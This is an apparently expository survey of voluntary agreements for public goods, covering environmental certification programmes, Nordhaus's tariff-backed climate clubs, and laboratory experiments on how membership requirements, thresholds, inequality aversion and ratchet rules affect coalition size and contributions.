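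All this depends on customers noticing how much the programme requires. If the label is worth 50 to a firm regardless of the requirement, the firm will join at any requirement up to about 5.8 units, and it gains most when the requirement is zero. Potoski and Prakash warn that a sponsor could build a reputation on strict standards and then quietly weaken them. Reputations change slowly, so this may work for a while. Firms worry about the opposite, that the sponsor will tighten the rules once they have invested too much to leave. Making standards hard to change helps with both problems. The International Organization for Standardization, which runs ISO 14001, requires approval from two-thirds of the members that helped develop a standard and three-quarters of all voting members.

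Firms must also do what they promised. At a requirement of 5, the firm described earlier, for which the label is worth 10 a unit, gains 9 if it joins honestly and 34 if it pays the fixed cost, takes the label and makes no extra effort. At a requirement of 9, it loses 7 if it complies and gains 74 if it cheats, so a very strict programme with no enforcement could fill up with firms that never meant to comply. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compared the rules of more than 400 programmes, also concludes that weak monitoring lets members shirk even under strict standards.

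Cheating eventually hurts honest members too. Suppose customers learn that only a share h of members comply, and they value the label according to average effort. The label is then worth 10hs, and an honest firm can gain at most 25h² − 16, whatever the requirement. This is negative when h is below 0.8, so if more than one member in five cheats, no requirement makes joining worthwhile for an honest firm of this kind. The programme would have to improve enforcement before changing the requirement could help. Better audits add to the fixed cost, which raises the lowest requirement at which joining is worthwhile.

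Real firms also differ in how far they already are from meeting the standard. Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 appealed most to firms with middling environmental records. Perhaps firms with the best records already had good reputations, and those with the worst had too much to fix.

### Tariffs in place of a low requirement

A climate treaty needs a different inducement, because countries don't sell themselves to customers under a label. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed using trade. Each member would keep its domestic carbon price at or above a common target, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, through a tax, tradable permits or both. Members would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, but not on imports from one another. The treaty could then set a demanding target, because the tariff would give countries a reason to join.

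He tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions, some of them single countries. In one calculation, the United States decides whether to join a club of the other high-income countries with a target of $25. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside, where it benefits from the others' emission cuts and makes almost none itself. With a 4 per cent tariff, it is $44.1 billion better off inside. Much of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by charging the tariff on the remaining outsiders. Even without that gain, it would be $7.4 billion better off joining, because as an outsider it would lose $15.6 billion to the members' tariffs.

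Nordhaus ran the model for four target prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10 per cent. He counted a coalition as stable only if no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together, a tougher test than the usual one, which considers one party at a time. These are some of the results:

| Tariff on outsiders | Target carbon price | Regions taking part (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 0 |
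| 1% | $25 | 9 |
| 2% or more | $12.50 or $25 | 15 |
| 2% | $50 | about 3, unstable |
| 6% | $50 | 13 |
| 9% | $100 | about 4, unstable |
| 10% | $100 | fewer than 15 |

Without a tariff, no region joins even at the lowest target, as the ten-player model predicts for a fixed requirement. A starting coalition of the countries that had accepted limits under Kyoto also collapsed every time when there were no penalties. With a tariff, the target affects how many regions join, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target while the cost of paying the tariff doesn't change. At medium tariff rates, so few regions join at a $100 target that the average carbon price across the world is lower than with a $50 target.

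He assumed greater climate damage whenever he set a higher target, so comparing the targets does not isolate the effect of the target itself. In a separate calculation, he held the damage at $25 a ton and the tariff at 5 per cent. Every region stayed in until the target passed $34, and then some began to leave. Lowering a target that was already below $34 would therefore have added no members, because every region already belonged.

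Regions that burn a lot of carbon for each dollar of output were the hardest to attract. South Africa took part in 45 per cent of the cases with a tariff, and Canada in 88 per cent.

### Objections to the climate club

A tariff on all imports appears to conflict with existing trade law. Nordhaus accepts this and would amend the law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation against it, but countries that expected to be outsiders would have to agree to the amendment. He replies that most regions, including some that stay out, do better with such a club than without one, provided the carbon price and the tariff are modest. But in 69 of 600 combinations of region and terms, the region ended up worse off than with no agreement.

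The model's results depend heavily on its ban on retaliation. A country that formed a club by itself and put a 2 per cent tariff on the rest of the world would gain, and the United States would gain $23 billion a year. It is hard to believe that other countries would not retaliate. The assumption is easier to accept once most countries have joined and few are left to retaliate, but the club must first grow that large, and Nordhaus says there is no clear answer to how it would start.

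Another complaint is that the tariff ignores how much carbon went into making the goods. Many earlier proposals would tax imports by their carbon content. He argues that this would put little pressure on outsiders, because most of their emissions come from things they don't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates. He also finds that what a flat tariff would cost an outsider is fairly close to the harm it does by staying out. The United States would cause about $16 billion a year of damage abroad by staying out, and a 2 per cent tariff from everyone else would cost it $10 billion.

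The tariffs could still damage trade. In the model, they cause losses of only $0.7 billion a year, against climate gains of $228 billion, with a $50 target and a 6 per cent tariff. That loss estimate leaves out the risk that governments would start to use tariffs for other causes or to protect their own industries. Nordhaus therefore says that countries should adopt the scheme only if its benefits are clear and worth the risk. He would also exempt poor countries until they reach middle income.

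### Rewarding members or penalising outsiders

The same inducement can be a reward or a penalty, depending on what parties had before. *The strength of weakness* (2020) describes a proposal that would reward India and China with access to rich countries' markets on terms that non-members would not get. The climate club's tariff is a penalty because it worsens the terms on which outsiders already trade. Every member has to receive the reward, so a larger agreement requires more rewards, whereas a penalty applies only to those who stay out, and nobody has to impose it if everybody joins.

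A threat works only if outsiders expect members to carry it out. They have reason to doubt that members would abandon a climate treaty under the clause requiring everyone to join, because doing so would hurt the members too. Most trade sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. European sanctions on Russian energy companies, for example, are likely to raise energy prices in Europe. Nordhaus argues that a small uniform tariff instead benefits the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers bear part of the cost. This makes the threat credible as long as the tariff stays small and the other side doesn't retaliate.

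Promised rewards can also fail. A clean river is a public good for customers too, so each may leave it to others to pay extra for responsible firms' products. Potoski and Prakash observe that people are more willing to tell pollsters they favour green products than to buy them. Rewards are more dependable when the people who give them also benefit. People buy organic food partly because they expect it to be healthier, and appliances with the American government's Energy Star label save their owners money on electricity.

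Regulators can encourage membership by offering lighter supervision, as the EU does in its code of practice for AI developers. But this doesn't guarantee a large membership. Coglianese and Nash found that the American government programmes with the most valuable regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. They attribute this to the link between a programme's design and its rewards.

A label that starts as a reward sometimes becomes a condition of doing business. Potoski and Prakash suggest that investors might not reward a chemical company for joining its industry's programme, but might penalise it for staying out once its competitors have joined. Membership then protects the company from a loss, but its managers may struggle to justify the expense to colleagues who see no gain from it.

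## The laboratory test of lower requirements

Dannenberg and colleagues designed their experiment to test Finus and Maus's argument that modest terms could attract members even without a label or a tariff. Players earned nothing from membership itself and could gain only if the coalition supplied more of the public good.

### The game in Magdeburg

The experiment took place at the University of Magdeburg in Germany in May and July 2009, where 500 students played the ten-player game worked through earlier. Each student played only one version, and each version had 100 students in ten groups.

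In the version without a coalition, students simply chose what to contribute. In two others they could first join a coalition, which required either the full amount that was best for its members jointly or half of it. (Two further versions let players propose the requirement themselves.)

The ten students in a group stayed together throughout but did not know who the others were. They played two practice rounds and then ten that counted. In each round with a coalition, all ten decided at the same time whether to join. The software then set the members' contributions according to how many had joined. In a coalition of four, for example, each member contributed 20 units under the full requirement and 10 under the half requirement. Members had to contribute exactly the set amount, while outsiders could choose any amount from 0 to 100.

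After the last round, the researchers drew one of the ten rounds at random and paid each student €1 for every 100 points earned in it. Students earned €10.68 on average, plus €1 for turning up.

### Predictions and results

The table compares the theory's predictions with the results. Contributions are in units per student and payoffs in points per student, both averaged over members and outsiders.

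| | No coalition | Full requirement | Half requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition size, predicted | none | 3 | 6 |
| Coalition size, observed | none | 3.50 | 3.22 |
| – first five rounds | none | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| – last five rounds | none | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Contribution, predicted | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Contribution, observed | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| – first five rounds | 15.7 | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| – last five rounds | 8.9 | 10.9 | 7.9 |
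| Payoff, predicted | 475 | 715 | 955 |
| Payoff, observed | 905 | 959 | 727 |

The theory accurately predicted the size of the full-requirement coalition but was wrong about almost everything else. It predicted that halving the requirement would double the membership, but the coalition was slightly smaller, a drop that could easily be due to chance. When Dannenberg and colleagues estimated what influenced each student's decision to join, the half requirement had no significant effect. With only ten groups in each version, the experiment might have missed a gain of a fraction of a member, but the theory predicted a gain of three.

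Contributions came out in the opposite order to the one predicted. The researchers treated each group's average over all ten rounds as one observation and compared the versions with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the groups and checks whether those from one version tend to rank higher. Groups with the half requirement contributed less than groups with no coalition, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Groups with the full requirement contributed about as much as groups with no coalition.

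Much of the gap in average contributions follows from the size of each coalition and what it required of members. If each coalition had always been its average size and every outsider had contributed 5 units, the average contribution would have been about 9.4 under the full requirement and 6.0 under the half requirement. The observed averages are each about 2.5 units higher, either because outsiders contributed more than self-interest would suggest or because the occasional large coalition raised the average. The lower requirement reduced each member's contribution without bringing in more members to compensate.

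The half requirement looks less harmful in the later rounds. Students without a coalition cut their contributions from 15.7 units to 8.9, a decline common in public goods experiments. Contributions fell much less in groups with a coalition. Over the last five rounds, groups with the full requirement contributed more than those without a coalition, although the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Groups with the half requirement by then contributed about as much as those without a coalition. Membership in the half requirement groups had risen only from 3.1 to 3.3, so experience did not bring them noticeably closer to six members.

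### Did it pay to join?

Under the half requirement, joining was worth the money according to the theory's payoffs, so a lack of gain does not explain why students stayed out. The next table shows what a student gains by joining when two to five others are already in, and how far behind each outsider the student then ends up. It assumes that outsiders contribute 5 units.

| Others already in | Gain from joining, full | Gain from joining, half | Points behind each outsider, full | Points behind each outsider, half |
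|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 44 | 200 | 31 |
| 3 | −75 | 50 | 375 | 75 |
| 4 | −200 | 44 | 600 | 131 |
| 5 | −375 | 25 | 875 | 200 |

If three others are in the half-requirement coalition, a student receives 550 points by staying out and 600 by joining. That 50-point gain was small: it was worth 50 cents if the draw picked that round for payment, which had a one-in-ten chance, so joining raised the student's expected payment by 5 cents.

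About a third of students joined under either requirement, even though joining was less rewarding under the full one. If each of a student's nine companions had joined independently, as often as students did on average, joining would have earned the student about 38 points a round under the half requirement and lost the student about 140 under the full requirement. Any explanation therefore has to account both for students who joined at a loss under the full requirement and for those who turned down a gain under the half requirement.

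### Coordination

The students had to decide whether to join without knowing what the others would do, and the half requirement made this harder. Under it, each member of a coalition of two contributes 5 units, the same as a self-interested player would contribute alone, so a student who expected only one other person to join would achieve nothing by joining. The theory also does not specify which six of the ten students should join and which four should stay out and earn more.

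However, uncertainty about who will join does not by itself explain a coalition of three. Under the half requirement, if every student joined with a probability of 60 per cent, none could gain by behaving differently, and the average coalition would have six members. Under the full requirement, the same calculation gives a probability of 12.5 per cent and an average of 1.25 members. The theory therefore predicts a large difference between the two agreements even when students cannot coordinate. Uncertainty could have kept the half-requirement coalition small only if students also expected very few others to join, and ten rounds with the same group gave them time to correct that expectation.

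The students do not seem to have responded much to one another's choices. The size of the coalition in one round had no significant effect on whether a student joined in the next, although in theory a larger coalition is more tempting to leave. A student's own previous choice mattered far more. The estimates imply that a student who had just been a member had about a 62 per cent chance of joining again, compared with about 19 per cent for one who had just stayed out. Many students apparently settled into joining or staying out and switched only occasionally, whatever the terms of the agreement.

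### Falling behind the outsiders

A player may also refuse a profitable place in a coalition because outsiders profit more. At the coalition sizes the theory predicts, each member earns 200 points less than each outsider under either requirement. The lower requirement therefore does not narrow the gap, and six people have to accept it instead of three.

A model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt makes it possible to estimate how much envy would be needed to stop the coalition from growing. It adds up the amounts by which others are ahead of a player, divides by the number of other players, and subtracts some multiple e of the result from the player's payoff. The fourth member of the half-requirement coalition gains 50 points but falls 75 behind each of six outsiders, which comes to 450 points, or 50 when divided among the nine others. This player joins only if e is 1 or less.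 The limit falls to 0.6 for the fifth member and 0.28 for the sixth. A group with moderate envy could therefore easily stop at three or four. (The calculation leaves out any discomfort that outsiders feel about being ahead, which would encourage them to join.)

Under the full requirement, though, the third member gains nothing by joining and falls 200 points behind each of seven outsiders, so even slight envy should keep this player out. If envy alone mattered, the coalition would be smaller under the full requirement than under the half requirement. Envy may therefore explain why some players stayed out under the half requirement, but it makes the observed coalition of 3.5 members under the full requirement harder to explain.

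*Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2016) provides more direct evidence that people turn down such places. The experiment also used groups of ten, but the software made members contribute only if enough had joined for each to gain. Otherwise nobody contributed and everyone received 8 experimental dollars, each worth ten US cents. Players could decide at any time, and their screens showed how many had joined and how many more the coalition needed, so they could see when refusing would keep it from forming.

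The experimenters varied the number of members needed and the gap between what members and outsiders earned. Each row of the table covers 52 attempts to form a coalition.

| Members needed | Gap | Where | Attempts that succeeded | Average size when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7 | University of Massachusetts Amherst | 96% | 4.3 |
| 3 | $15 | Appalachian State University | 75% | 3.2 |
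| 6 | $7 | Appalachian State University | 87% | 6.3 |
| 6 | $15 | University of Massachusetts Amherst | 62% | 6.2 |

When the coalition needed three members and the gap between outsiders' and members' earnings was $15, a quarter of the attempts failed, leaving everybody with $8. A coalition of three would have paid each member $11 and each outsider $26. If players had cared only about their own earnings, every attempt would have succeeded. Widening the gap lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points when the coalition needed three members and by 25 when it needed six.

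These comparisons are harder to interpret because they use students from two universities. McEvoy and Stranlund took the Massachusetts results from earlier experiments and added the Appalachian State ones later. But the wider gap hurt in both comparisons, and it was tested at Appalachian State when the coalition needed three members and at Massachusetts when it needed six. If students at one university were simply more cooperative, the wider gap would have appeared to help in one comparison and hurt in the other.

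Coalitions that needed six members also succeeded less often than those that needed three, whether the gap was wide or narrow. These differences were smaller and only partly significant. McEvoy and Stranlund had expected the opposite, since a larger coalition leaves fewer outsiders to envy, and they suggest that larger groups are harder to coordinate. Of the four combinations, a wide gap with a need for six members had the lowest success rate. That combination comes closest to what the half requirement demanded in Magdeburg.

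Dislike of inequality can make coalitions smaller or larger. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* shows that players who resent free-riders may either block an efficient coalition or insist on a larger one, which leaves fewer people outside. In another laboratory study, *How social preferences influence the stability of a climate coalition*, most players disliked inequality, and the coalitions were usually unstable but larger than self-interest would predict. A player who dislikes inequality between members and free-riders can avoid it by staying out or reduce it by persuading others to join. In Magdeburg, the students could not talk or attach conditions to joining, so staying out was much easier.

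### How much good a new member does

The students who joined the full-requirement agreement at a loss may have cared about the benefit to the group. When a fourth player joins under the full requirement, the combined payoff of all ten players rises by 2,100 points, although the newcomer loses 75. Under the half requirement, the combined payoff rises by only 1,044 points. A generous student therefore gives up less by joining under the lower requirement, but also does about half as much good. These two effects could roughly cancel out and leave membership unchanged, although the Magdeburg experiment did not separate them.

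Other experiments have found that people are more willing to join when the public good is worth more. *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* (Burger and Kolstad, 2009) reports an experiment with 80 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who played in eight groups of ten. In each round, each student put all their tokens into either a private or a public investment. A token in the private investment returned one point to its owner. A token in the public investment returned points to all ten students, 0.3 each in four of the groups and 0.6 each in the other four. When coalitions were possible, students first decided whether to join, and the members then voted on where to put all their tokens. The majority's choice bound everyone in the coalition.

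Self-interested members would vote for the public investment only if they got back at least what they put in. At a return of 0.3 this takes four members, who each receive 1.2 points per token, while at 0.6 it takes only two. Once the coalition reached that size, nobody else would have a reason to join. The theory therefore predicts that a more valuable public good will attract fewer members. But the average coalition had 3.5 members at the lower return and 5.1 at the higher one, a statistically significant difference even though it rested on eight groups. Burger and Kolstad suggest that students placed more value on making others contribute when those contributions were worth more, but they admit they have no good explanation.

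Asking less of members is different from lowering the return on what they contribute. A higher return and a higher requirement both increase the good that members do, but only the higher requirement makes them contribute more to do it. The experiment therefore shows only that people respond to the benefits of cooperation differently from how the self-interested model predicts, and that a lower requirement could discourage people from joining because the agreement would achieve less.

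Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay (2025), in *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods*, found the same pattern with 108 participants at Virginia Tech in groups of six. The average coalition had 2.8 members when the return was 0.3 and 4.3 when it was 0.7. They also built social preferences into the payoffs by basing part of each participant's payoff on what the group's lowest earner received. A participant's own earnings counted for 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the payoff. In their model, people join if the weight on their own earnings is no higher than the return on the public investment, so a higher return should bring in more members.

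Participants who met this condition were about 20 percentage points more likely to join than those who did not, but the model fit their choices only loosely. It predicted that participants with an 80 per cent weight on their own earnings would never join at either return, yet they joined 49 per cent of the time. At the lower return, it predicted that those with a 20 per cent weight would join and those with a 50 per cent weight would not, but the 50 per cent group joined more often (58 per cent against 45). The higher return raised membership among all three types, including those for whom the model predicted no effect.

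Burger and Kolstad also tested whether people are less willing to join when they are unsure what the public good is worth. They introduced a one-in-three chance that the public investment would pay nothing and raised its return by half otherwise, which kept the average return the same. This hardly affected membership, which was 3.45 at the lower return and 5.05 at the higher one. The share of tokens put into the public investment fell from 48 to 42 per cent. But the students learned whether the investment would pay before they contributed, though after they joined, so they had good reason to withhold their tokens when it would not. The fall in contributions is therefore poor evidence that uncertainty discouraged cooperation.

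### An agreement that asked for less than students already gave

Another difficulty is that the Magdeburg students contributed an average of 12.3 units when there was no coalition, whereas the theory assumes 5. A half-requirement coalition of three had no depth, because it required only 7.5 units from each member, less than the average student gave without a coalition. It would need five members to require more than that average. A full-requirement coalition of three did have some depth, since it required 15 units from each member.

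The rules made this worse because the software fixed each member's contribution. A student who would have given 12 units without an agreement had to give 7.5 as a member of the half-requirement coalition. Most real agreements set a minimum and let members give more. Preventing members from giving more may therefore explain some of the shortfall compared with the groups that had no coalition, and the same low requirement set as a minimum might have done less harm. It is harder to guess whether a minimum would have attracted more members, because it would have given generous students less reason to stay out but given the others no new reason to join.

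### How far the result reaches

The experiment tested a single reduction, to an internalisation ratio of 0.5. In the theory, a ratio just below 0.35 brings in all ten players, leaving no outsiders for members to envy. A group might find that easier to accept than a coalition of six. But the coalition would need more members before it raised contributions appreciably, because at that ratio a coalition of three would require only about 5 units from each member, the same as a self-interested player would give alone. A smaller reduction, to 0.75, should attract just one more member, and an experiment of this size could easily miss that.

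All ten players also had the same costs and benefits. Real negotiators often lower a requirement to win over one important but reluctant party, such as a large polluter, and an experiment with identical players cannot reproduce that. Governments and companies also have more at stake than students and more time to study the terms, so they might follow their financial interests more closely, which would favour the theory.

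The software made every member pay, so the experiment tested whether lower terms attract members but not whether they help members comply. Better compliance is one of the main arguments for asking less, because impatient members may keep to modest terms but not to ambitious ones.

No one appears to have directly replicated the half-requirement treatment, so the finding still rests on ten groups at one university. In the published version of the study, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), the abstract instead focuses on comparing commitments that the researchers imposed with those that players set for themselves, and it does not mention the half requirement. The experiments by Burger and Kolstad and by Ball and colleagues could not test a smaller requirement, because contributions in both were all or nothing.

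Other experiments make the failure less surprising. Dannenberg and Gallier (2019), in *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems*, reviewed 38 experiments in which people could choose the rules for cooperating. Almost all the rules improved cooperation once adopted, but people often did not adopt them. One of the main obstacles was a remaining incentive to free-ride, which the half requirement also left in place.

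The students also had no say in the terms. They could accept the half requirement or stay out, and they had to choose before they knew how many others would join. In negotiations, a lower requirement is often a concession that one party wins from the rest, and a party that helped set the terms may feel differently about signing them.

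## Experiments on who sets the requirement and when it binds

In two more versions of the Magdeburg experiment, students set the requirement themselves. When joining was voluntary, coalitions averaged 5.07 members under the student-set requirement, compared with 3.50 under the fixed full requirement and 3.22 under the fixed half requirement.

### The lowest-proposal rule

In the voluntary version, each of the ten students first decided whether to join. The members then learned how many had joined, and each privately proposed a minimum contribution between 0 and 100 units. The smallest proposal became the minimum for every member. After seeing the list of proposals, members chose contributions at or above that minimum. Outsiders made no proposals and contributed whatever they liked. The other version worked the same way, except that all ten students had to be members.

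A member that proposes a low figure to keep its own costs down also lets everyone else contribute less. In a coalition of five, a common contribution of q units brings each member 50q points and costs it q², so all five do best at 25 units. If the lowest of the other four proposals is 15, proposing 25 leaves the minimum at 15, while proposing 10 lowers it to 10 and cuts the proposer's payoff from 525 points to 400. If the lowest of the other proposals is 30, proposing 25 lowers the minimum to 25 and raises the proposer's payoff from 600 points to 625.

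Proposing 25 is weakly dominant, meaning that it is at least as good as any other proposal, whatever the others propose, and sometimes better. When all ten students are members, the same reasoning leads each to propose 50, the best level for the whole group.

Members may still fail to reach that level. If two members propose 10, neither can raise the minimum alone, so neither has reason to change its proposal. If members always proposed the full level, joining would be no more attractive than under the full requirement, so the theory would again predict a coalition of three. Dannenberg and colleagues show that larger coalitions are possible if proposals depend on how many join. For example, all ten might join if they expected everyone to propose 50 in a complete coalition and only 5 in a smaller one.

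The table gives average contributions in units per student and average payoffs in points.

| | Members | Contribution | First five rounds | Last five rounds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | none | 12.3 | 15.7 | 8.9 | 905 |
| Lowest proposal, joining voluntary | 5.07 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 13.4 | 1,060 |
| Lowest proposal, everyone included | 10 | 22.1 | 16.8 | 27.5 | 1,419 |

Membership was higher than under the fixed requirements, and the difference was significant at the 1 per cent level. The evidence on contributions is weaker. In a comparison of group averages, contributions were higher under both versions of the rule than without a coalition, but the differences were significant only at the 10 per cent level.

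Including everyone made little difference at first, but contributions rose over the rounds. Some groups reached the ideal 50 units, while others stayed far below it because a few students kept proposing low minimums. Dannenberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Henrik Orzen in which groups of four often reached the best possible outcome by the final round. A group of ten is more likely than a group of four to include someone who holds the rest back. In the voluntary version, contributions fell over time, and average membership fell from 5.3 to 4.8.

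### Why members stopped short of the full level

On average, members of the voluntary coalitions contributed 83 per cent of the full level for a coalition of their size, including what some gave beyond the minimum. The binding minimum was often lower, especially in large coalitions. For each coalition size, the next table shows the minimum implied by the researchers' estimates halfway through the experiment and the highest share of the full level at which the theory predicts a stable coalition.

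| Members | Binding minimum, estimated | Highest stable share, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 80% |
| 5 | 66% | 66% |
| 6 | 59% | 56% |
| 8 | 44% | 43% |

The estimates come from a straight line fitted to widely scattered results, but the match is close, which surprised Dannenberg and colleagues. When students chose the terms themselves, they settled on roughly the modest ones that Finus and Maus had recommended. However, the students chose their terms after they knew how many had joined, whereas in the theory modest terms are set first and attract members.

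The researchers could only speculate about why members didn't go further. Some may have disliked falling behind the outsiders. In a coalition of five, each member ends up 600 points behind each outsider at the full level, but only about 250 behind at 66 per cent of it. Another possibility is that members struggled to coordinate, because each additional member might make a low proposal.

Students were also less likely to join after a round with a stricter binding minimum, measured as a share of the full level. The estimates imply that, after a round with five members, a member had about a 76 per cent chance of joining again if the minimum had been half the full level, and 72 per cent if it had been the full level. For someone who had stayed out, the chances were 25 and 21 per cent. If students kept joining at those rates, coalitions would average about 5.1 members under the half-level minimum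 and 4.3 under the full-level one.

So asking less may attract members, but too few to detect reliably by comparing the full and half requirements. However, groups chose these minimums themselves, so the estimates are weaker evidence of causation than a comparison between randomly assigned requirements.

The lowest-proposal rule attracted more members than the half requirement even though its members contributed a larger share of the full level. One likely reason is that joining carried little risk. A student who joined could see how many others had joined and then propose 5 units, which obliged nobody to contribute more than a self-interested player would give anyway. Students may also have been more willing to accept terms they had helped set. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the rule both gave members a say in the terms and let them see how many had joined before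 they made a proposal.

### Waiting for enough members

A participation threshold also protects members, because it binds nobody until enough have joined. In *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) tested thresholds in groups of ten, with and without automatic compliance. Each member supplied one unit of the public good, and outsiders supplied none. The two versions with automatic compliance appear to be the ones whose results McEvoy and Stranlund later reused in their study of inequality.

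In the other two versions, members could break their promise. To discourage this, they paid for inspections, at a cost of about 8 experimental dollars each. A member who broke the promise saved 4 dollars but had an 80 per cent chance of being inspected and fined 6 dollars, for an expected fine of 4.80 dollars. Each row covers 52 attempts.

| Members needed | Compliance | Attempts that succeeded | Members who complied | Average units supplied (of 10) |
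|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | automatic | 96% | all | 4.10 |
| 6 | automatic | 62% | all | 3.81 |
| 6 | members pay for inspections | 54% | 68% | 2.46 |
| 10 | members pay for inspections | 88% | 71% | 6.31 |

The researchers set the first three thresholds at the size of the smallest coalition whose members would be no worse off than without an agreement. This is also the stable size in this game. Paying for inspections raises that number from three to six, because more people must contribute before the benefits cover the extra cost. In theory, member-funded enforcement should therefore have increased the supply from three units to six. Instead, the supply fell from 4.10 to 2.46.

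To find out why, the researchers ran the version in the second row, which had the same total cost per member and the same threshold as the version with inspections, but made compliance automatic. Supply was 3.81 units, 2.19 fewer than predicted, because many coalitions never formed. Allowing members to cheat reduced supply by another 1.35 units. Honest members of coalitions with inspections earned an average of 7.67 dollars, slightly less than the 8 dollars everyone received when no coalition formed.

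McEvoy and colleagues had no firm explanation for why so many people cheated when the expected fine exceeded the saving. Cheating cost a participant only about 8 US cents on average, and the instructions gave the chance of inspection and the size of the fine but not the expected fine. Harsher penalties might have reduced cheating, but they would not have stopped people from refusing to join.

Requiring all ten to join raised the supply to 6.31 units. Members complied at about the same rate as before, but coalitions formed far more often, even though a single refusal was enough to prevent one. When the threshold was six, up to four people could stay out and benefit without paying, but when it was ten, anyone who refused to join received only the 8 dollars.

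### Refusing first

The order in which people decided helps explain the failures at a threshold of six. McEvoy's *Not It* examined the same two combinations of cost and threshold, with automatic compliance. In theory, people who can see one another's decisions should hurry to refuse, because once enough have refused, the rest must join or lose the agreement.

When three members were enough, most of the first four decisions were to join, and refusals tended to come later. Only 30 per cent of the coalitions that formed had exactly three members. When the coalition needed six, at least half of the participants in each of the first four positions refused. Of the coalitions that formed, 88 per cent had exactly six members, and in 41 per cent the last person to decide determined the outcome.

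The cost of contributing may have caused part of this change. Someone who joined a coalition that already had enough members lost a net 4 experimental dollars in the cheaper version and about 12 in the more expensive one. The lower cost may therefore have brought in people whose membership was not needed, which self-interested players would not do under the theory of fixed requirements. But McEvoy raised the cost and the threshold together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

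He also could not tell whether coalitions failed because participants coordinated poorly or because they were willing to lose money to deny others a free ride. Coordination should have been easier than in Magdeburg because participants could see whether the coalition still needed them. At the higher threshold, they were also more likely to join when more people already had. Early members may therefore encourage others to join, even though each new member brings the group closer to the point where no one else needs to.

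### Letting the group choose the threshold

Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2013), in *Minimum participation rules for the provision of public goods*, compared three rules: everyone must join, only some must join, or the group first tries for everyone and falls back on partial membership if that fails. They describe requiring everyone to join as the most effective rule once a group has established it, because it leaves no outsiders. In the experiment with paid inspections, this requirement was also easier to satisfy than a lower threshold of six.

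Groups can also choose their own threshold. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports an experiment with 72 people who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round, they voted on how many members an agreement would need, and for one minute they could see the others' votes and change their own. The most popular number became the threshold, and each person then decided whether to join. Contributing cost a member 10 and returned an average of 4.5 to each of the six people in the group.

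In half of the groups, every contribution was useful, so it was best for all six to join. In the other half, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so it was best for three to join and pay while the other three stayed out and still benefited.

| | All six contributions useful | Only three useful |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group chose the best threshold | 72% | 49% |
| Rounds in which an agreement formed | 85% | 48% |
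| Average contributions per round | 4.8 | 1.95 |
| Share of the possible gain over no agreement | 80% | 32% |

When every contribution was useful, groups that chose a threshold of six almost always formed an agreement. When only three were useful, groups chose a threshold of three in 59 rounds but failed to reach it in 31 of them. In 18 of those failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold. Someone who dislikes inequality may vote for three hoping to stay out, but refuse to be one of the three who contribute. In another quarter of the rounds, these groups chose a threshold of six, although three of the contributions would be wasted. Participants voted and joined in similar ways whether their returns were equal or unequal, so the pattern did not depend on everyone having the same stake.

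In a 2009 experiment by Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl, players first chose whether to join a coalition, and its members then voted on whether to contribute. Dannenberg and colleagues report that groups could create effective institutions this way but were less likely to do so when some players tried to free-ride. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports that average earnings in the 2009 experiment were 60.5 per cent of the maximum, compared with 87.5 per cent when groups voted on a threshold beforehand and needed all six members. The two games also differed in other ways, so the threshold vote may not account for the whole gap.

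### Commitments that may only rise

An agreement can start with modest terms and try to make them stricter later. Under the Paris Agreement, each country's new climate target must go beyond its previous one. Carlo Gallier and Bodo Sturm tested a similar rule in 2021. Alt, Gallier and colleagues then looked for a way to improve it in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (2022).

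Participants played in groups of four and received 100 units of laboratory money in each period. A self-interested player would contribute 15 units, while the group as a whole did best if each member contributed 90. Under the ratchet rule, people could raise their contributions from one period to the next but not lower them. They played five phases of five periods each, starting again from zero in each phase. Everyone in a group took part, so the experiment tested how much people contributed but not whether they would join.

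The rule should make no difference to self-interested players, who would contribute 15 units in every period. But people who would like to cooperate can no longer start high and cut back if the others fail to follow, so they can protect themselves only by starting low. In the first period, they contributed about 25 units less than people without the rule. By the fifth, they were contributing about 5 units more, which was too little to make up for the low start.

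Alt and colleagues combined the ratchet with the lowest-proposal rule. At the start of each phase, all four participants proposed a minimum for the first period. The lowest proposal was binding in some groups and only a recommendation in others. The table shows average contributions per period, converted from the researchers' measure of cooperation.

| | All phases | First phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
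| No rule | 44 | 50 | 39 |
| Ratchet only | 33 | 41 | 29 |
| Ratchet with a recommended minimum | 41 | 51 | 38 |
| Ratchet with a binding minimum | 52 | 46 | 56 |

With the ratchet alone, groups achieved 24.5 per cent of the possible increase from 15 units to 90. A binding minimum raised this to 49.3 per cent. A recommended minimum appeared to help at first, but its effect over the whole experiment was not statistically significant. People who had initially respected the recommendation responded when others ignored it, and the group's recommended minimum in the next phase dropped by about 6 units for each participant who fell short.

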